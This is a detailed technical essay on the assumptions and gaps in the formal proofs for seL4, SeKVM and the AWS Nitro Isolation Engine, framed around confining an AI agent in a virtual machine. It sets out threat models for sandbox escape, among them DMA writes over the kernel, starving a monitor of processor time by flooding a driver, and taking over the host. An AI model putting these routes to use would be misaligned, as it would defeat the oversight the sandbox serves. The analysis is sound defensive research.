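The proofs assume that the processor's behavior matches its formal model, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. Heiser notes that Arm and RISC-V now have formal specifications of their instruction sets. But a given chip may not follow its specification, and some attacks work by making chips misbehave.

A less obvious assumption is that the kernel's own memory behaves in a standard way, so that a value stays where the kernel put it. The proofs fully cover the page tables that keep programs apart, but the kernel's own instructions also use virtual addresses. If the kernel changed a page-table entry it relied on, an address could suddenly refer to different memory, and the next steps of the proof would describe the wrong bytes. The team identified conditions that would prevent this and proved that the kernel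 meets them. Isabelle checked those proofs but could not check that the team had thought of every condition. On this point, the Foundation writes, "you have to trust us". A more detailed model, in which every access by the kernel goes through the page tables, would remove the assumption.

Confidentiality requires a more complete model, because a secret can leak through anything a program can observe. Toby Murray, lead author of seL4's confidentiality proof, and Paul van Oorschot, who had not worked on the kernel, describe one such leak in *BP* (2018). They report that the proof team had warned in its paper that the theorem might miss processor registers the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a leak of this sort on the verified platform. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so two programs with no permission to communicate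 could have signalled to each other. The theorem was still true of the model, which did not include that piece of state.

The team then searched for similar gaps by proving a confidentiality property of a much more detailed model of the Arm instruction set. They connected the result to the kernel's model but had not published it by 2018. Khakpour and colleagues independently proved similar properties for ARMv7 processors. Even the detailed model differs from real chips in places. Arm's manual describes some results as "UNKNOWN", meaning they can vary from one moment to the next, but the model returns the same unspecified constant every time. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this difference affects isolation, but finding it required a close reading of about 7,000 lines of definitions. The detailed model also leaves out time, as the kernel's own model does.

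### Devices that write to memory

Network cards and disk controllers usually use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them copy data to and from memory without the processor executing an instruction for each byte. The proofs' assumption about DMA is the most important one for anyone who wants to confine an agent in a virtual machine, because the agent may control such a device.

Suppose seL4 occupies physical memory between 1 and 2 MB, and a virtual machine has the range from 1,024 to 2,048 MB, along with its own network card. Whenever code in the virtual machine uses an address, the processor's memory-management unit (MMU) looks it up in page tables that lead only to the virtual machine's range, so no instruction in the virtual machine can reach the kernel's memory. But the card bypasses the MMU and stores each incoming packet at whatever physical address its driver gives it. An agent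 that has taken over the guest operating system controls the driver. If the driver gives the card an address at 1.5 MB, the card writes the next packet over part of the kernel, without the agent making any request that the kernel could refuse. The processor is then no longer running the program that the seL4 team verified.

This can also happen by accident. A guest operating system does not normally have the real addresses of its memory. Unless the hypervisor makes the guest's addresses match the real ones, a non-malicious driver may give the card the wrong address.

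The seL4 proofs exclude DMA by assuming that only the processor and its MMU access memory directly. The kernel cannot enforce that assumption on its own. When a developer asked on the project's mailing list in 2015 how seL4 prevents DMA, Gerwin Klein, lead author of the original proof, answered that it doesn't, and that whoever builds the system has to check that the assumption holds. The builder can withhold every device that uses DMA, which Klein thought was sometimes enough for simple systems. Otherwise the driver and the device become part of the trusted computing base.

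An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) does for devices what the MMU does for programs. It sits between the devices and memory, and looks up every address that a device uses in a table under the kernel's control. For a virtual machine v with memory M(v) and a device d that v controls, let T(d) be the set of physical addresses that the IOMMU lets d reach. The kernel is safe from stray writes by the device if

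T(d) ⊆ M(v),

because M(v) contains none of the kernel's memory. In the example, T(d) contains only addresses between 1,024 and 2,048 MB, so the IOMMU blocks the write at 1.5 MB.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the versions of seL4 that support an IOMMU, on Arm and x86, are unverified. A builder therefore has to choose between a verified kernel that cannot restrict DMA and an unverified configuration that can. Klein's statement that with an IOMMU "seL4 is in control and you're fine" may be good engineering advice, but the proof does not support it. In 2026 Heiser's group was still working on a clean model for IOMMU support, and the Foundation's roadmap includes no project to verify it.

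Even with an IOMMU, a driver on some processors can halt the whole system by writing to a read-only device register. The Foundation's remedy is to verify the driver or to put a verified component between the driver and the registers.

Operators can avoid much of the problem by keeping devices away from the agent. A trusted driver controls the network card, and the agent's virtual machine only sends requests to that driver. Engineers have begun to prove such drivers correct. The company Galois verified an Ethernet driver written in C against a model of the device that it reconstructed from Intel's datasheet. Datasheets contain mistakes, so Liam Murphy and others at UNSW derive a device's specification from the chip's design files, a method that also shows whether the device has faults.

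GPUs are much harder to handle this way. A GPU uses DMA to fetch data and return results, and an agent that trains or runs models needs one, often with little software between the two, for speed. Verified graphics drivers still have far to go. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, against 4,775 for the Linux equivalent. In Heiser's design for a shop's payment terminal, the Ethernet, serial and timer drivers are all new and small, but the graphics driver is an existing Linux one inside a virtual machine. Heiser relies on an IOMMU to contain such drivers. In 2025, his *TS R&D Update* listed IOMMU support for LionsOS on x86, the usual choice for servers, as still to do.

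An agent that only needs to run ordinary code can work on a machine without a GPU, while its model runs elsewhere and exchanges messages with the sandbox. If the agent has its own GPU, the sandbox's isolation depends on the IOMMU, the kernel code that programs the IOMMU, and the GPU.

### The gap between the specification and what people want

Even if all seven assumptions hold, the specification may allow the kernel to do something nobody wanted. The seL4 Foundation warns on an older page that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

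Let C be the set of behaviours that the code can produce, A the set that the specification allows, and U the set that people would object to if they saw them. Functional correctness gives C ⊆ A. It gives no information about A ∩ U, the objectionable behaviours that the specification allows. Now suppose somebody proves that every behaviour in A also belongs to P₁, the set of behaviours that respect integrity. Then

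A ∩ U ⊆ U ∩ P₁.

Any unwanted behaviour that remains must respect integrity. If the specification had let a program write to memory without authority, the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. Proving a second property P₂ narrows the remainder to U ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂, and so on. Confidentiality is a property of pairs of runs rather than single behaviours, but proving it narrows the gap in the same way.

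To close the gap, the team would have to prove that A ∩ U is empty, which requires a formal definition of U. But U depends on what people want, including things they have not thought of yet. Any formal definition of it would be another specification that could also be wrong. Heiser accepts this and says that people's expectations of a specification are inherently informal.

In July 2026 one part of the gap was still open in a very practical place, the reference manual. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody had proved that the specification does what the manual tells programmers to expect. Such an expectation has the form of a Hoare triple,

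{P} call {Q},

which means that if P is true before the system call, Q is true when it returns. For the call that collects a signal from another program, P might be that a signal is waiting. Q would then be that the caller has received the signal and that nothing else the caller can see has changed, apart from what the manual describes. Even for this simple case Sison's group had to prove new facts about the specification.

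If no signal is waiting, the proof is harder because it has to combine more steps into one triple. The kernel suspends the caller, handles any number of unrelated events, and wakes the caller when another program sends the signal. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had done this for a call that waits on another program, and reports that his group's proofs are almost complete for a few cases. Anyone verifying a VMM, or any other program that enforces rules on an agent, needs these triples to connect that program's proof to the kernel's.

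The seL4 developers also run ordinary tests on code they have already verified, to look for surprises in the specification and to check that the kernel's interface does what its designers intended.

### The case against program proof

The argument about specifications is much older than seL4. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. Their main objection was about how people come to believe proofs. Mathematicians often make mistakes, and Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The three argued that mathematics works because mathematicians find errors as they explain proofs to each other, simplify them, and use the results elsewhere. They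 thought a program's proof was too long and dull for anyone to do this, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all.

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know how reliable the program is, or what happens when conditions exceed its limits. Designers who believe that a system cannot fail also remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. De Millo and colleagues added that this was nothing to fear, because the message would never appear for any real program.

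That prediction was wrong. They also saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying it from scratch, but the seL4 team updates its existing proofs whenever it merges a change into the kernel. Leslie Lamport, who replied to them in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, credits them with some excellent observations but thinks they compared a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

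The objection about unread proofs is much weaker if the proof assistant can be trusted. Isabelle's designers kept the part that must be correct small, and a separate small program can check its proofs again. A bug in the checker would do harm only if it let through a false step in the seL4 proof and that step hid a real flaw in the kernel. The Foundation also assumes that higher-order logic, in which the team wrote the proof, is consistent. If it isn't, the foundations of much of mathematics are inconsistent too. Both risks are smaller than the risk from a device with unrestricted access to memory.

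People still have to read the theorem and its assumptions, which is difficult even for experts. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Murray and van Oorschot compare the assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which customers discover after the disaster. In February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explained on its own website why the proofs do not guarantee this.

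Murray and van Oorschot also point out that a proof can impose conditions that a real system doesn't meet. The confidentiality theorem requires device interrupts to be off. A builder who cares only about leaks through memory may reasonably leave them on, but then the theorem doesn't cover even those leaks. A version for that case may well be provable, but nobody had proved one. Changes made for a proof can also create weaknesses outside its model. The scheduler the team added for the confidentiality proof may have introduced new timing channels.

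The seL4 team replies that every system depends on assumptions like these. Linux also needs its assembly code, boot code and hardware to be correct, along with millions of lines of C. Klein wrote in 2009 that the proof takes thousands of lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves attackers and defenders with the same short list of places to look. The Foundation considers an exhaustive list of assumptions an advantage because reviewers can focus on a few small, specific pieces.

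This is a good reason to prefer seL4 to Linux, but a weaker answer to the inevitable-bug argument, because a capable agent can read the list too. The list is also less complete for hardware than for code. Isabelle rejects the proof if any C function reachable from the kernel's entry points has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption. But it cannot detect a register or device that the model leaves out, which is how the proof missed the leak that Lyons found.

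Murray and van Oorschot ask how much a proof is worth when one of its assumptions fails, and leave the question open. For seL4, the answer depends heavily on which assumption fails. The missing piece of processor state broke confidentiality on one platform but did not let any program change another's memory, whereas none of the guarantees hold if a device can overwrite the kernel.

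## Which versions of seL4 are proved

An seL4 proof applies only to a verified configuration, which is a specific combination of processor, board and build options. If an operator enables a second processor core, or hardware support for virtual machines on an x86 processor, the proof does not cover the resulting kernel, even though most of its source code is the same.

The table shows the state of the proofs in late 2026. Most of it comes from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, but that page predates two results announced by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proof effort. In June 2026 Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof on RISC-V for the mixed-criticality (MCS) configuration, which also controls how much processor time each program may use. In August it finished the confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm.

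| Architecture | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary proof | Hypervisor mode | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Functional correctness only | Executable specification only |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, including integrity and confidentiality | In progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Functional correctness only |
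| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

No architecture has every seL4 proof and feature. The RISC-V proofs reach the machine code but do not cover virtual machines. The 64-bit Arm proofs do, but they assume the compiler is correct. The x86 proof omits the security theorems and the fast path for common messages. The RISC-V build and the 32-bit Arm build with the most proofs also lack support for floating-point arithmetic, which ordinary programs use routinely.

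The August result matters most for confining an agent, because it covers the virtual processors that guest operating systems run on. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft writes in an abstract published by the seL4 Foundation that the kernel loads a virtual processor's state into physical registers and may leave it there after switching to another program. Proofcraft therefore needed new proof techniques to rule out a leak.

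### Why a proof does not carry over

Part of any kernel is specific to its processor. For example, Arm and x86 page tables have different formats, so the code that edits them differs, as do its specification and invariants. Extending seL4's proofs to each new architecture has taken years. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, dates the proof of functional correctness to 2009 on 32-bit Arm, 2018 on x86, 2020 on RISC-V and 2024 on 64-bit Arm.

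Much of the proof is nevertheless the same for every architecture, because operations such as deleting a capability from a list work the same way on every processor. Proofcraft is therefore separating the general parts of the proof from the architecture-specific parts, so that engineers can maintain one copy of the general parts. *seL4® verification* (McInerney, 2024) reports that Proofcraft had done this for the invariants of the abstract specification and had moved on to the refinement proofs.

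Build options complicate verification even on a single architecture. Before a compiler translates C code, a program called the preprocessor replaces names with numbers and removes code that the chosen options switch off. The seL4 proof starts from the preprocessor's output, so the prover gets a different program as input for each set of options (Klein, 2025, *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*).

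Klein gives the example of a check that an interrupt number is no larger than maxIRQ, the highest number on the board. If the board numbers its interrupts from 0 to 187, preprocessing replaces the name maxIRQ with 187, and the prover gets only a comparison with that number. A proof step that mentions 187 fails on a board with a different limit, although the reasoning is the same. The kernel's table has one entry per interrupt, so the check keeps every access inside the table. Klein's remedy is to replace the number with a small C function that returns it. The name then survives preprocessing, and engineers can prove facts about maxIRQ that hold whatever its value. The compiler treats the function much like the number.

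Options that switch a feature on or off need a different remedy, because they change which code exists. Forty independent switches would produce 2^40 possible kernels (1,099,511,627,776, the figure Klein uses), too many to verify one at a time. Klein replaces the preprocessor's switch with an ordinary "if" statement, which stays in the code being verified. One proof then covers both settings as two cases. The compiler still removes the unused branch, so the binary does not change.

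When the project on board ports started, the proofs held for 5 of the 29 boards and machines that seL4 supported, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). Within a year, the share of Arm boards with a proof rose from 13% to 90%, and one new board needed no work from proof engineers. By November 2025, every supported Arm board had a verified configuration, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025). Only one of the five RISC-V boards in Klein's September 2025 list had a verified configuration.

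A board can count as verified even if it lacks some of the proofs. For instance, the Foundation's page lists the i.MX8MM board with only the functional correctness proof. An operator has to check which theorems apply to the exact build.

### Several cores

Every proof in the table is for a kernel running on one core, where a system call counts as one uninterrupted step. On several cores, other code can run during the call.

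Consider again the list of capabilities from the functional correctness example, this time with four entries, a ⇄ b ⇄ c ⇄ d. Core 1 deletes b while core 2 deletes c:

1. Core 1 reads b's neighbours, a and c.
2. Core 2 reads c's neighbours, b and d.
3. Core 1 points a forwards to c, and c back to a.
4. Core 2 points b forwards to d, and d back to b.

Reading forwards from a now gives a, c, d, so the program still holds c, which core 2 was supposed to delete. Each core ran the correct deletion code, and either deletion would have worked on its own. The number of possible orders also grows quickly. Two sequences of 10 steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two of 100 steps in about 9 × 10^58.

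Lewis (2024), in *seL4® Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, points out that existing methods for proving concurrent code suit small, self-contained algorithms. seL4 is larger, and its parts depend heavily on one another. For example, the derivation tree can link capabilities held by programs on different cores. Lewis's group has built a trial framework based on rely-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for each core includes the conditions that core relies on the others to respect and the conditions it guarantees to them. The group wants to keep as much as possible of the existing proof, which is more than a million lines long.

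The existing multicore version of seL4, called SMP, has one kernel for all the cores and a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time. The lock prevents the faulty deletion above, but a proof would have to show that the lock is correct. Programs on other cores also keep running while the kernel works. If the kernel read a length from a program's memory, checked it, and then read it again, another thread of the same program could change the length between the two reads. A proof has to show that the kernel never depends on such a value staying the same.

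The alternative is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core with its own memory and data structures. Let K(i) be the memory that belongs to the kernel on core i, and W(j) the memory that core j, including its kernel and programs, can write to. If

W(j) ∩ K(i) = ∅ whenever i ≠ j,

then no core can change another kernel's data in the middle of a step. Each kernel is then in nearly the same position as a kernel on a single-core machine, and most of the old proof can apply to it.

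The multikernel is less convenient for user programs because they have to handle communication between cores, as McLeod (2022) notes in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*. In one arrangement, described in an answer on the project's forum (*Unikernel vs SMP vs Multi-Kernel docs?*), a client hands its request to a helper on its own core. The helper writes the request to shared memory and interrupts the other core, where a second helper passes it to the server. The multikernel may still be faster overall. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW measured about 50% overhead on critical operations in the SMP version, because seL4's system calls are so short that managing the lock takes up much of the time.

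Lewis's plan reaches a full proof in stages. Proofcraft first verifies the new code for interrupts between cores as if that code ran alone, which it had done by 2024. It then lists the conditions that keep the kernels apart and proves them one by one, still without concurrency. Next it generalises the specification so that several kernels can occupy different parts of memory. In the last stage, it proves functional correctness with all the cores running at once. Klein reported in April 2026 that the work was still in progress, and the project is due to finish in the third quarter of 2028, according to the seL4 Foundation's roadmap.

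Riverside Research has prototyped a third design for x86, in which the kernel runs on only one core and programs on the other cores forward their system calls to it. This avoids running two kernels at once, but so far the group has only a preliminary idea for a proof.

### Control of processor time

An agent can defeat a monitor by leaving it no processor time, without reading or changing its memory. The integrity theorem doesn't rule this out. Scheduling priorities help, but a program with priority over the monitor can still keep it waiting. For example, if a network driver has priority over the monitor, an agent can flood the driver with packets so that the driver keeps running and the monitor can't.

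In MCS, the kernel controls processor time through capabilities, as it does memory. A thread runs only while it has a scheduling context, an object that limits it to a budget Q in every period T, or a fraction Q/T of the processor. Heiser describes a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds in every 100, and an Ethernet driver with a budget of 2 microseconds in every 10. However many packets arrive, the driver takes at most 20% of the processor, which leaves 80 milliseconds in every 100 for the loop. A shared service can also count the time it spends on a request against the client's budget, so an agent cannot gain time by giving work to a driver.

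The ordinary kernel guarantees time more crudely, through the fixed turns that the confidentiality proof requires. A partition keeps its turn even when it has nothing to do. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single timetable into the kernel. Proofcraft has now implemented and verified a way to switch between timetables while the system runs, so virtual machines can have long turns while they start and shorter ones afterwards.

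MCS was hard to verify because it changes so much of the kernel. McInerney says it increased the code by about 15%, added new kinds of object and new system calls, and changed existing invariants. One of his examples is a loop that merges parts of a thread's budget. The kernel stores the budget as a queue of refills, each an amount of time that becomes available at a certain moment. The first refill must be at least 2W, where W is the longest time the kernel can take to handle an event. If it is too small, the kernel keeps merging it with the next one until the total is large enough. With W = 10 microseconds and refills of 5, 8 and 12, the first refill grows from 5 to 13 and then to 25, which is more than 20, so the loop stops. If the whole budget were only 15, the kernel would run out of refills to merge. The team therefore had to prove, for the entire system, that every scheduling context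 has a budget of at least 2W.

The RISC-V proof establishes only functional correctness. Proofcraft is porting it to 64-bit Arm, and the Foundation's roadmap lists the C proofs for completion in the third quarter of 2027. The integrity, confidentiality and binary proofs still have to follow. According to Proofcraft's *seL4 verification roadmap*, MCS can become the default version once all existing proofs cover it.

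Even a complete set of these proofs would not show how long the kernel takes, which matters because a program due to run may have to wait for the kernel to finish. Establishing that time requires a separate analysis of worst-case execution time. The seL4 team published one in 2011, but Sillitoe reports that it became unusable around 2017, when its main tool had no maintainer and there were no reliable figures for the speed of processor instructions. He is now reviving the analysis for MCS on 64-bit RISC-V.

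### An x86 server and an Arm server

Suppose an operator wants to run eight agents on an ordinary 64-core x86 server, each in its own Linux virtual machine. The kernel must use the processor's virtualization features and several cores, and it needs an IOMMU if the virtual machines are to control devices directly. The verified x86 configuration includes none of these. The software exists, since Heiser's group has a virtual machine monitor that boots Windows on x86, but no seL4 theorem applies to the kernel the operator would be running.

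The operator would still benefit from a small kernel that shares most of its code with a verified one, but would not have the guarantee. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a virtual machine escape in this kind of build. To stay within the x86 proof, the operator would have to use one core and rewrite the agents' software to run directly on seL4. Even then, the operator would have functional correctness but not the integrity theorem.

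This is a serious gap, because x86 dominates the server market outside the largest cloud companies, according to Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025). Neutrality is building a hypervisor called Atoll for x86 servers, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes it as extending the kernel's correctness proof and platform support.

The operator could instead buy a 64-core Arm server and use only one core. Somebody would first have to port seL4 to the machine, which is harder than it sounds because the boards in Klein's list are mostly small embedded ones. The 64-bit Arm proofs could then cover the kernel's C code in hypervisor mode. They would show that no agent can write to another's virtual machine without authority and, if the operator also meets the strict conditions on interrupts and scheduling, that no agent can learn another's secrets through the channels in the model. The compiler,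 boot code and IOMMU remain outside the proofs, so a trusted driver should again control the network card. Eight virtual machines sharing the one core equally would each get only 1/512 of the server's processing power.

To use the other 63 cores, the operator has to give up part of the proof. The weaker choice is the SMP version with virtual machines, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) called unverified and "not thoroughly tested", though people generally assumed that it worked. A multikernel would keep each copy of the kernel close to the code that Proofcraft verified, but the operator would rely on unproved claims that the boot software divides memory correctly and that the cores never interfere with one another's kernels. If the cores share an IOMMU, its configuration has to match the same division of memory.

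## Verified hypervisors from SeKVM to the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

Operators who need many cores and many virtual machines have alternatives to seL4. SeKVM, which researchers at Columbia University presented in 2021, is a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses its Nitro Isolation Engine to separate customers' virtual machines on its newest Arm servers. Both teams put the code that enforces isolation into a small core and verified that core rather than the whole hypervisor.

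### A small core that checks every request

The idea goes back to John Rushby, who coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. A separation kernel divides a machine into isolated compartments and does nothing else. Other software determines which compartments exist, how much memory each gets and when each runs.

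Most of a hypervisor's code deals with policy and devices. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) report that KVM and the Linux kernel around it total more than two million lines. They extracted a core of 3,800 lines, called KCore. The rest, which they call KServ, includes the host's Linux kernel and runs with less privilege than KCore.

When a virtual machine needs more memory, the two parts divide the work as follows:

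1. The virtual machine uses an address with no memory behind it, and the processor passes control to KCore.
2. KCore hands the problem to KServ, which picks a physical page and proposes it.
3. KCore checks that the page does not belong to KCore itself or to another virtual machine, and that no device assigned to anyone else can reach it.
4. KCore removes the page from KServ's page tables and adds it to the virtual machine's.
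5. When the virtual machine gives the page back, KCore fills it with zeros before KServ can reuse it.

If KServ proposes a page that belongs to another owner, KCore rejects it, whether the cause is a bug or an attacker who controls KServ. The security theorem therefore holds for every possible KServ and doesn't require a specification of Linux. The seL4 proofs treat user programs in the same way, and seL4's hypervisor mode also leaves the VMM outside the kernel.

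This division protects the data in each virtual machine, which is not quite the same as confining an agent. Suppose an agent exploits a bug in KServ's code for virtual network cards and takes over the host's Linux kernel. KCore still stops it from reading other virtual machines' private memory, but the agent has left its own virtual machine and controls the host's network drivers. A cloud customer worried about a malicious neighbour is still protected. For an operator who wanted to keep the agent off the network, however, the sandbox has failed at its main purpose. The operator therefore has to count KServ as part of the TCB, even though the customer does not. KServ also decides when each virtual machine runs, so an agent that controls it can stop a monitor in another virtual machine from running.

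### Proof on several processors

CertiKOS, a 6,500-line kernel from Yale University, has had a full multicore proof since 2016, while the seL4 project does not expect one until 2028. The CertiKOS method, which SeKVM extends, analyzes one processor at a time and records every operation on shared data in a log. Entries from the other processors come from an "event oracle", which stands in for whatever those processors might do. The proof assumes only that the other processors follow certain rules, such as taking a lock before changing the data it protects, so the result holds for every order of events.

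Locks make this manageable. While one processor holds the lock on a list, no other processor can add a log entry that changes the list, so the proof can treat everything done under the lock as a single step. Two such sequences can then occur in only two orders, however long they are.

Li and colleagues found that this reasoning fails for page tables, because the MMU reads them without taking any lock. In a simplified version of their example, physical page 7 is free and page 8 contains a secret belonging to virtual machine M. Virtual machine N, which runs on two cores, needs a page. Correct code takes the lock, writes 7 into N's page table and releases the lock. Faulty code also takes the lock, but writes 8 and immediately overwrites it with 7 before releasing the lock. Both leave the same page table, but with the faulty code, N's other core can use the entry between the two writes and read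 M's secret.

CertiKOS's model leaves out this behaviour of the MMU, so its kind of proof would accept both versions. To reject the faulty one, Li and colleagues list the values that someone reading the table could see during the operation:

- specification: old value, 7
- correct code: old value, 7
- faulty code: old value, 8, 7

They then require the code's list to be a sublist of the specification's. The faulty code fails because 8 is not in the specification's list. With this condition, they could build the proof in 34 layers, each relying only on the specification of the layers below it, and still be sure that no layer hid a leak.

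On top of these layers they proved that KCore protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data. As with seL4, the confidentiality theorem compares pairs of runs that differ only in a secret. In ordinary use of KVM, however, a virtual machine may encrypt a secret and give the result to KServ to send over the network. If the secret differs between the two runs, so does the encrypted packet, which would be a leak under a strict theorem. The proof therefore replaces anything KServ reads from a deliberately shared page with a number that depends only on KServ's own state, so any remaining difference between the runs is an unintended leak. This approach assumes that virtual machines encrypt what they send through KServ.

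The security proofs also exposed most of the bugs the team found while verifying KCore. In these cases the code matched its specification but the specification was insecure, so a proof of functional correctness alone would have missed them.

SeKVM's proof goes further than seL4's in two respects. It includes KCore's 400 lines of assembly, although the team translated them by hand into the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq). It also covers the requests that control the IOMMU, and so includes the restriction on DMA that seL4 leaves to the system's builder. The team's second paper, *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (2021), uses a more detailed hardware model for the lowest layers, including the caches and TLB that seL4's model leaves out.

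Li and colleagues still trust the compiler, Rocq and their model of the machine. They assume the system starts in a clean state and has somewhere safe to store its keys, and they exclude side channels, including timing channels. Their hypervisor runs unmodified guest operating systems on several cores with a modest loss of speed.

Columbia's announcement, *Columbia Engineering Team Builds First Hacker-resistant Cloud Software System* (Evarts, 2021), said that major cloud companies were already exploring how to use SeKVM. AWS eventually built its own system, and *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), AWS's notice to other researchers, names seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM as inspirations.

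### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon (2025) announced the engine in December 2025 along with Graviton5, an Arm server processor with 192 cores. On June 10, 2026, AWS made the first two types of Graviton5 machine, M9g and M9gd, available to all customers. The engine is always on, so customers get it without changing their software.

Since 2017 AWS had relied on a single program, the Nitro Hypervisor, for isolation, device drivers and business logic. Its developers had not designed it for verification. On Graviton5 machines the Nitro Hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, but it runs with less privilege and must call the Nitro Isolation Engine for any operation that touches a guest's memory or registers. The engine controls the second stage of address translation. A guest's own page tables produce addresses that the guest treats as physical, and a second set of tables,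 which only the engine can change, converts them into real physical addresses.

AWS wrote the engine from scratch in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The team used only a subset called μRust. μRust omits features that are hard to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which function to call as it runs. The team then defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant the seL4 team also used.

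Each function has a contract in the form {P} function {Q}, like the triples for seL4's system calls. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor requesting to be turned on. It must already be on to make the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. The formal version is far longer because it describes the machine in detail and includes the checks the request has already passed.

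The phrase "changes nothing else" would be exhausting to prove if every contract had to mention the whole machine. The team therefore used separation logic, in which P ∗ R means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, one satisfying P and the other satisfying R. Its most useful rule is

if {P} function {Q}, then {P ∗ R} function {Q ∗ R}.

A contract needs to describe only the memory that the function uses. Everything else, such as another guest's data, belongs to R and does not change.

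To prove that a function meets its contract, the team works backwards from the required result to the weakest condition that guarantees it. Suppose a line of code adds two unsigned 32-bit numbers, x and y. The addition is safe if

x + y ≤ 2^32 − 1.

If the contract specifies that x and y are both below 2^31, their sum is at most 2^32 − 2, so the condition holds and this step of the proof is complete. The contracts also require every function to finish, so a function that meets its contract cannot loop forever, stop with a runtime error or access memory it shouldn't.

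Mulligan put the proof at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and by June 2026 it had grown to 330,000 as its coverage expanded. That is comparable to the length of seL4's proof when its developers first announced it, though seL4's is now much longer.

### What confidentiality means for the engine

For the security proofs, the team wrote a simpler specification in which each request to the engine is a single step, and connected it to the detailed contracts by refinement. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged.

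Amazon Science describes a confidentiality condition of the same kind as the one in the seL4 proof. If an observer cannot tell two states apart before a step of the engine, the observer must not be able to tell the resulting states apart either.

A guest does have to reveal some information, however. If it asks for an operation on a device, for instance, other software has to see the request to carry it out. The theorem therefore allows certain "declassification" flows. In the notation of the seL4 theorem, with O for the observer, the property is roughly

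if s ∼O t, and the guest releases the same permitted information in both cases, then s′ ∼O t′.

SeKVM's treatment of encrypted packets has the same purpose. The value of both systems' proofs depends heavily on what information they permit to flow. If that included a guest's entire memory, the theorem would be true but worthless. The definition of the observer also matters, because an observer who sees very little can learn very little. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Chong and Dockins call their definition "expansive". A reviewer would want to read it and the list of permitted flows first.

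### What lies outside the proof

Mulligan's notice said that the team had proved the engine correct for "all operations". In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe narrower coverage, although the proof had grown by 70,000 lines by then. They say the proof covers the main requests for managing virtual machines, the requests guests use to turn virtual processors on and off, and various utility requests. It covers only some of the code that handles aborts, which occur when the processor stops a guest's instruction or memory access and passes control to the engine.

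The team has yet to verify the code that manages PCI devices. PCI is the standard connection for network cards, disk controllers and GPUs, so this code matters for the DMA problem described earlier. The team also has yet to verify the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices and other processors to a guest. An agent inside a virtual machine can deliberately cause aborts and interrupts, so it can probably reach some of the unverified code, which AWS has only tested.

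Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS also assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The proof therefore stops at the source code, as seL4's does on 64-bit Arm. The specification includes a model of the Graviton5 processor. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, the team generated executable code from its specifications and used it to test whether the real system conforms to them. Such tests can reveal mistakes in the model, though they may miss rare ones.

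Concurrency is harder to assess. The team verified the engine's locks and similar components with two other tools, Iris and Verus. Verus automatically checks Rust code against a specification (Parno, 2026, *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*). Correct locks are necessary on a 192-core chip, but SeKVM's page-table example shows that they are not enough, because the MMU reads page tables without taking locks. The engine manages the same kind of page table. Amazon Science's June 2026 account left the team's reasoning about concurrent code to a later post, so it does not establish whether the proof would catch a wrong entry that exists for only a moment.

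### Who can check the claims

Anyone can download seL4's source code and proofs, check the proofs in Isabelle and read the theorems. An operator can compile the kernel and install it on a machine of their choice. Li and colleagues published the interface of SeKVM's core, their assumptions and the main steps of the security argument, enough for other researchers to judge what the theorem means.

AWS has published less of what an outsider needs to check its proof. The most useful part is AutoCorrode, an open-source library that contains the definition of μRust and the tools for reasoning about it, which researchers can use to look for mistakes in the method. Participants in a tutorial for the PLDI 2026 programming-languages conference could work through proof exercises taken from the engine. AWS has also issued a white paper on the scope and assumptions of the proof.

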